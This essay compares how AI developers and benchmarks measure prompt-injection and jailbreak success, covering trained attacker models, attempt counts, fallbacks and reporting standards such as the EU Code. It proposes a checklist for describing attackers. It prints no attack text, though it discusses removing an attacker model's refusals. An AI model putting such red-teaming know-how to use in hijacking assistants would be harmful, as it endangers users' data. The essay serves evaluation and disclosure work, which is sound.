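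The September figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The test now has 110 environments, and every model that appears in both cards has a lower rate without safeguards in September. Opus 5 went from 3.70% to 2.09% and Sonnet 5 from 0.93% to 0.28%. The attacks had broken Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 environments, but they broke Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, in only 18 of 110. Dropping 19 environments can't explain this, because even if the attacks had succeeded in all 19, 52 of the 71 would remain. Fable 5's safeguards or the test settings must have made a difference too, but Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the results.

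Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were on Opus 4.8. The success rate was about 17% after a fallback and about 1% otherwise.

### Two results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 on scenarios from the late 2025 contest. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The second result comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

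| | OpenAI's test | The IPI benchmark in the Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | GPT-Red, which could query the target | Contestants, attacking other models in early 2026 |
| How the testers chose them | GPT-Red submitted its preferred draft | 1,130 attacks that worked on several models |
| Scenarios | Late 2025 contest | 28 newer scenarios |
| What the rate counts | Share of attempts | Chance of success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
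| Version tested | Without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products | Public endpoint, perhaps with extra safeguards |
| Result | Below 4% | 3.1% for 1 attempt, 20.0% for 15 |

Most of the conflict disappears when the results are counted the same way. On the IPI benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is also below 4%. If attempts succeed 4% of the time on average, the success rate within 15 attempts could be anywhere from 4%, if the attacks always succeed on the same cases, to 46%, if every case is equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent. A result of 20.0% is well inside that range.

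The two tests may have measured different things, even though their results of 3.1% and "below 4%" are close. An attacker that can practice on the target should do much better than a list of attacks written for other models, yet GPT-Red did about as well as the list. One likely reason is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and was unusually good at resisting them. Another is that the IPI attacks are strong, because the benchmark keeps only those that succeeded on several models, and most of what contestants submit fails on every model. The benchmark's scenarios are also newer and include agents that operate a computer. The published results can't separate these explanations.

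OpenAI's other test with contest attacks shows more clearly how the selection and age of attacks affect results. None of the human-written attacks from the late 2025 contest succeeded against GPT-5.6, but 3.1% of those from early 2026 did. Both were fixed sets from Gray Swan's contests, so a developer could have reported either 0% or 3.1% as the success rate of human attacks on GPT-5.6.

Differences between the endpoints probably don't explain why Anthropic reports the higher figure. OpenAI tested without its products' extra safeguards, while the IPI benchmark used a public endpoint that may have had some. Any such safeguards would have lowered the IPI result. The model version could matter, since attacks succeeded against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, 30.4% and 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts.

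The benchmark is reasonably fair to Anthropic's competitors in one respect, because Claude ran without probes or auto mode. But it can't rank every model. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly. In July, Anthropic therefore marked the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a target in the contest, as not directly comparable. In September, it left out the models that had been targets.

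Results from the larger September version of the benchmark are again not comparable with earlier ones. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Gray Swan added attacks from a later contest and the tests began to include fallbacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% from July therefore can't be compared with a September result for a newer model.

### What the other companies disclose

In February, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic had published about Opus 4.6 with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own models. Only Anthropic reported how attack success rose with the number of attempts, how much the safeguards helped, and how well its agents could evade monitoring. Outsiders filled some of the gaps. For example, the testing firm Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time in its baseline test and 78.5% in conversations with several turns.

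OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since disclosed much more about their attackers in research papers. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red in more detail than Anthropic describes Shade in its cards, which omit the model Shade runs on and how much computation it uses. But outsiders can't run GPT-Red on other companies' models, and OpenAI hasn't published results for it against Claude or Gemini.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a collection of adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against old, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. Testing several generations with the same attacks makes it possible to compare results over time. In later work, Kurakin and colleagues also name each attacker model and give its attack budget.

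A customer would learn little from any single figure in these sources, as the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash show. On the September version of the IPI benchmark, it was the most robust model from outside Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. In the Google DeepMind experiments, four Gemini attackers hijacked it in 18% to 69% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

Useful figures for Meta and xAI again come from outsiders. Meta's Muse Spark had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts on the July IPI benchmark, the lowest of any model from outside Anthropic at the time. The nearest equivalent for xAI is Timm and colleagues' search for universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. Because that search tested jailbreaks instead of prompt injections, the two results don't show which company's model is safer.

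### Keeping an old attacker in the test

A developer has to replace an attacker that no longer succeeds, but it can keep running the old one alongside the new one as a reference. If the old attacker's model, instructions, scenarios, number of attempts and judge stay the same, any change in its success rate must come from the target, its safeguards or chance.

Anthropic could have done this in May. The earlier Shade could not break its latest models, so the card would have shown a rate of roughly 0% for Opus 4.8 next to the 7.03% from the retrained version, and readers would have seen that the increase came from the attacker. The September card does include such a comparison, so readers can tell that Opus 5 did not become much easier to attack between July and September. Anthropic plans to use the stronger Shade as its main coding test from now on. If it drops the earlier one, results from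 before and after the next change of attacker will again be impossible to compare.

Having both results for a few models doesn't allow anyone to convert old rates into new ones. Suppose that replacing the attacker always multiplied the odds of success by the same number:

multiplier = odds with the new attacker / odds with the old attacker,

where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A developer could then measure the multiplier on one model and apply it to all the earlier results. In the September data, the multiplier is about 13 for Fable 5.1, 62 for Fable 5, 80 for Sonnet 5 and 360 for Opus 5. Fallbacks distort some of these figures, but they are much too far apart for a conversion to work. The developer has to report two separate series.

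A reference attacker is most useful for detecting regressions. If the earlier Shade succeeded in 5% of attempts on a new model after years near zero, something would have gone wrong in training. Once its success rate reaches zero, it can't measure further progress, so the developer has to run the new attacker on old models as well. Anthropic did this in May with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Gray Swan could make the comparison fairer by training the new attacker on models that don't appear in the results, so that no target is at a disadvantage because the attacker trained against it.

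A developer could also test one old model in every card as a reference target. If its settings and safeguards were frozen, any change in its result would reveal a change in the test. A copy of Mythos 5 without fallbacks would have served this purpose in September. The earlier Shade should again have succeeded in about 0.45% of attempts against it, which would have indicated that the fallback caused the 9.70% for Fable 5.

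The reference attacker also has to stay out of the developer's training data, which rules out GPT-Red for OpenAI's own models. An outside firm such as Gray Swan could more easily keep an attacker unchanged and private, and could run it on every company's models, with the safeguards on and then off. The IPI benchmark already does something similar with fixed attacks, but no company has published results from a shared adaptive attacker.

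## What do standards and rules ask about the attacker?

Companies' results would be easier to compare if a standard specified what to test against. It could require the same attacks for every model, or it could set the attacker's resources, such as people, time and money, and let each tester choose the method.

### Fixing the attacks

The best precedent is AutoAttack, a test for image classifiers that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks and counts a classifier as resisting on an image only if all four fail. Users have no settings to adjust, so they can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the model's own paper had reported, often by more than 10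 percentage points.

AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that calculates new changes to images for each classifier, so a developer can't pass by memorizing old ones. But it isn't tailored to how a particular defense works. RobustBench, a leaderboard built on AutoAttack, therefore lists a lower accuracy if someone finds a more effective attack.

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tried to do the same for language models. It included a list of harmful requests, a shared judge and 18 attack methods, which its creators ran against 33 models and defenses. Some methods, such as GCG and PAIR, write new attacks for each target, while others reuse jailbreaks people had already written. Later researchers, including Panfilov, Feng and Ehghaghi and their colleagues, mostly kept the requests but used their own attackers, so in practice HarmBench standardized the test cases more than the attacker.

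HarmBench also gave an early example of a standard attack becoming a training target. It trained a model to resist GCG, and the model then resisted GCG much better than it resisted PAIR.

A fixed test suite also determines the form of the attack. Cisco (2026) criticizes HarmBench and AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, for testing only single messages. In Cisco's own tests, the success rates for single messages and for conversations differed by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite and by 55 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding gaps in free benchmarks. Still, a difference that changes direction between models is a problem for any ranking based on single messages.

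The current example of a fixed suite is the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons. Version 0.5 first measured how safely a system responds to ordinary harmful requests, then applied widely known jailbreaks to see how much worse it did. The main result is

resilience gap = safety score without jailbreaks − safety score with jailbreaks.

MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than without it. The gap between the two scores separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the model's ordinary failures, but it can be misleading on its own. A system that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points, and one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, although the first is safer in both conditions. A small gap can also mean that the jailbreaks were weak. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the results without the models' names, so customers cannot use them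 to choose a product. MLCommons has since published version 1.0.

MLCommons wants companies to use the benchmark in a regular cycle of testing and improvement. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but it makes the benchmark a training target, and training on it can raise a model's score without making the model better at resisting other attacks.

A hidden set of similar attacks can show how much of the improvement is general. Suppose the gap falls from 20 points to 4 on the public attacks and from 20 to 15 on the hidden ones. Then only about 5 of the 16 points gained on the public set carry over to unseen attacks, and only to those of a similar kind.

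### Fixing the resources

Security standards often describe an adversary by its resources. The EU's rules on protecting models from theft, for example, define a "non-state" threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers have their own infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

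A standard for jailbreak tests could use the same form. It might give two experienced red-teamers ten working days and $5,000 of computation, and let them use whatever methods worked best against the model being tested. The developer would have no list of attacks to train on.

The results would be harder to repeat, though, because two teams with the same budget may find different things. They would also be harder to compare over time, because models improve and computation gets cheaper. The same $5,000 buys a stronger attacker each year, so a new model could do worse than an older one only because its testers had better tools.

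A budget also doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. In the Google DeepMind experiments, attackers with the same number of attempts had very different success rates. A developer that wanted a good score could spend the full $5,000 on a weak attacker. A standard that sets a budget therefore also has to set a minimum level of skill or require evidence that the attacker is strong.

Testers can also fix the level of success and report what it costs to reach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announces Timm and colleagues' test, ranks four models this way. A cost is easier to compare with a criminal's budget than a success rate is. But that test uses fixed attacks, so the cost is only an upper limit, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

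### What the EU Code requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most demanding wording. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that companies can withdraw at any time. But the Code offers a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act, so signatories have good reason to treat its contents as requirements.

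The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition. The chapter concerns "systemic" risks, which always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it clearly doesn't cover a prompt injection that makes an assistant recommend the wrong flour.

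In tests of these risks, companies must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example through better instructions, more tools or further training. A tester who only asks the model a few direct questions and records its refusals does not meet this requirement if the scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain the model and run it for weeks.

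The Code sets a minimum for the tester's ability and leaves the method open. However, the company writes the scenarios, so the minimum is low if it considers only novice attackers, although the scenarios have to be appropriate to the risk.

Companies must separately test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, using techniques that are at least state of the art. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. After Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses with adaptive attacks, a company could hardly argue that a list of old jailbreaks meets this definition, although the requirement doesn't mention adaptive attacks.

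The Code is more specific about resources. Testers must have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version where appropriate. The Code considers twenty business days long enough for most tests. Engineers must also look for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. This requirement covers the model under test, but the check is just as necessary for an attacker model, which might refuse to attack.

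The Code also has two provisions that matter when the attacker used in a test turns out to have been too weak. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for tests failing to bring out the model's full abilities. They must also update their assessment if new developments seriously undermine the earlier tests. A much stronger attacker would probably count as such a development, so a company couldn't rely indefinitely on a good result against an old one.

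### Who gets to see the details

Under the Code, a company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report must describe how the company ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and other resources the testers had. The company therefore has to disclose access and much of the attack budget. The Code doesn't separately require it to state the attacker model's name, the number of attempts or whether the attacker adapted, but a proper account of how the company ran the test would include all three.

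The company must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 1% of attempts succeeded, the chance that five random samples include a success is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The AI Office would usually receive five failed attacks. The Code partly deals with this by requiring any examples that matter for understanding the risk and letting the AI Office ask for more.

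The public can expect much less, because companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary describes the results at a high level, so a company could meet this requirement without mentioning the attacker.

The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. The AI Office can issue guidance in the meantime. Either would be an opportunity to ask explicitly for details about the attacker.

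### Voluntary guidance

The other main documents are only advisory, so none of them requires a company to disclose its attacker's model, budget, access or use of feedback. They differ in how much a company would disclose if it followed them.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. This format suits a fixed set of jailbreaks fairly well, but not an attacker that writes new messages for each target. CAISI, which produced the draft, expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

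CAISI's own research is clearer about adaptation. In its hijacking study, published by NIST, CAISI concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, and after the large red-teaming contest it again called for security evaluations to keep evolving. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is a reference work and sets no reporting rules.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but an insurer that set its prices by these results could make following it a condition of cover.

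The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, is less helpful because it excludes red-team testing, even when automated, and the interpretation of results.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and which threat actors they must stop. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify their conclusion. A developer who followed these steps would find it difficult to publish an attack success rate without a threat model, but the principles don't prescribe an attacker or a number of attempts.

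STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for companies that publish tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its checklist covers which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were active, how the company elicited the model's abilities, how it graded the responses and how people performed on the same test. These details concern the model under test, but when a second model does the attacking, readers need most of them for that model too.

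OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual covers eight phases of testing, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair, and emphasizes reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. Reproducing a model's attack requires knowing the attacking model's version, instructions, access and budget, so testers who want reproducible findings would have to record them.

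### A minimum description of the attacker

These documents cover most of what a reader needs. The EU Code covers access, resources and scoring, STREAM covers model versions and safeguards, and CAISI's advice on adaptation is a reason to report feedback. They offer the least support for reporting evidence that the attacker is strong, and the closest they come is the comparisons with human performance in the EU Code and STREAM.

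| Item | What the tester should report |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact attacker model, its tools and the general nature of its instructions |
| Refusals | Whether the tester removed them, how, and how often the attacker still refused |
| Training for attack | Whether the attacker trained to attack, against which targets and on which scenarios |
| Access | What the attacker could read and change, and what it knew about the defense |
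| Feedback | What it learned after each attempt, and whether it could revise its attack |
| Attempts and computation | Attempts per test case, total tokens or cost, and the rule for stopping |
| Selection of attacks | Who chose the attacks, from how many, and against which models they had worked |
| Judge | Whether a person, program or model counted successes, and its error rates on this target |
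| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether another model sometimes answered instead |
| Evidence of strength | Results on an easier target, a comparison with people, and whether successes were still rising at the end |

Suppose a company advertises that its email assistant "resisted 99% of attacks". With invented details, a version that meets the list could read:

> We tested version 2.1 of our assistant in 200 scenarios, which we fixed in advance. In each one, an outsider who had read our public description of the defense tried to make the assistant forward a private message by writing one incoming email. The attacker was an open model, Example-70B version 3. We gave it a tool for sending test emails and told it to revise its attack after each failure. We had retrained it to remove refusals, but it still declined 1% of the time. It had no training in attacking. It made 50 attempts per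 scenario, whether or not an earlier one had worked, and saw the assistant's reply and actions after each. The attempts used about 60 million tokens. We excluded no attacks. A program counted a success when the private message reached the outsider's address, and we found no errors in 300 results that we checked by hand. Our email filter was on, and no other model answered for the assistant. The attacker succeeded in 38 scenarios (19%) and in 100 of 10,000 attempts (1%). It had succeeded in 35 scenarios by the fortieth attempt. It succeeded in 164 scenarios against our previous assistant. In 20 randomly chosen scenarios, two professional red-teamers succeeded in nine and the attacker in four.

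The original claim was true, since 99% of attempts failed. But when the attacker could keep trying, it succeeded in 19% of scenarios. The attacker clearly works, because it broke the previous assistant in 82% of scenarios. It was probably weaker than the professionals, though 20 scenarios are too few to say by how much. It was also still finding new successes near the end, so a customer should treat 19% as a low estimate of what a persistent attacker could do.

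The full description is too long for an advertisement. A short version, with a link to the rest, could give the result per scenario, the attacker and the number of attempts: "An open model with its refusals removed hijacked our assistant in 19% of scenarios within 50 attempts."

### The case against full disclosure

A report that prints a working attack gives it to every criminal who reads it. Less obvious details can help criminals too. Naming an open model that attacks well saves them from searching for one, and describing the winning strategy may let a skilled person rebuild the attack.

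Most items on the list carry little of this risk. A reader who learns that an attacker had 50 attempts and could see each response still doesn't know what attack to write. Testers can keep the attack text and exact instructions private. For the most dangerous subjects, they can also describe the strategies and the attacker model only vaguely. But withholding even the number of attempts does more to protect a company's reputation than its safeguards.

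To keep attacks out of circulation, the EU Code gives the regulator the full report and the public a reduced one. Customers and outside researchers therefore depend on the regulator to notice when a test used a weak attacker. Independent evaluators can partly make up for this by publishing their own findings. Under the Code, a company's disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, but longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk.

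The other objection is that developers could train on whatever testers disclose. This applies mainly to the attacks themselves, and evaluators have ways to keep those out of training. The EU Code forbids companies from training on outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program that goes further by hiding its test data from developers. The program starts with models that process images and text and doesn't test resistance to attack, but a jailbreak benchmark could hide its data in the same way.

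Hiding the attacks doesn't solve the problem completely, because a developer that tests against the same private attacker every few months can learn its patterns from the results, even without seeing its messages. The organization that runs the test can limit this by reporting only overall scores and changing some of the attacks each time. But it has to share some examples of failures so that the developer can fix them.

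Secret tests also require more trust in the tester, because outsiders can't tell whether the attacks were weak, badly judged or unfair to one company's models. A second laboratory could inspect the attacks in confidence, rerun a sample and check whether the attacker matched its published description. The tester could release the attacks once it had retired them and developers had fixed the weaknesses, so that other researchers could check the old results.
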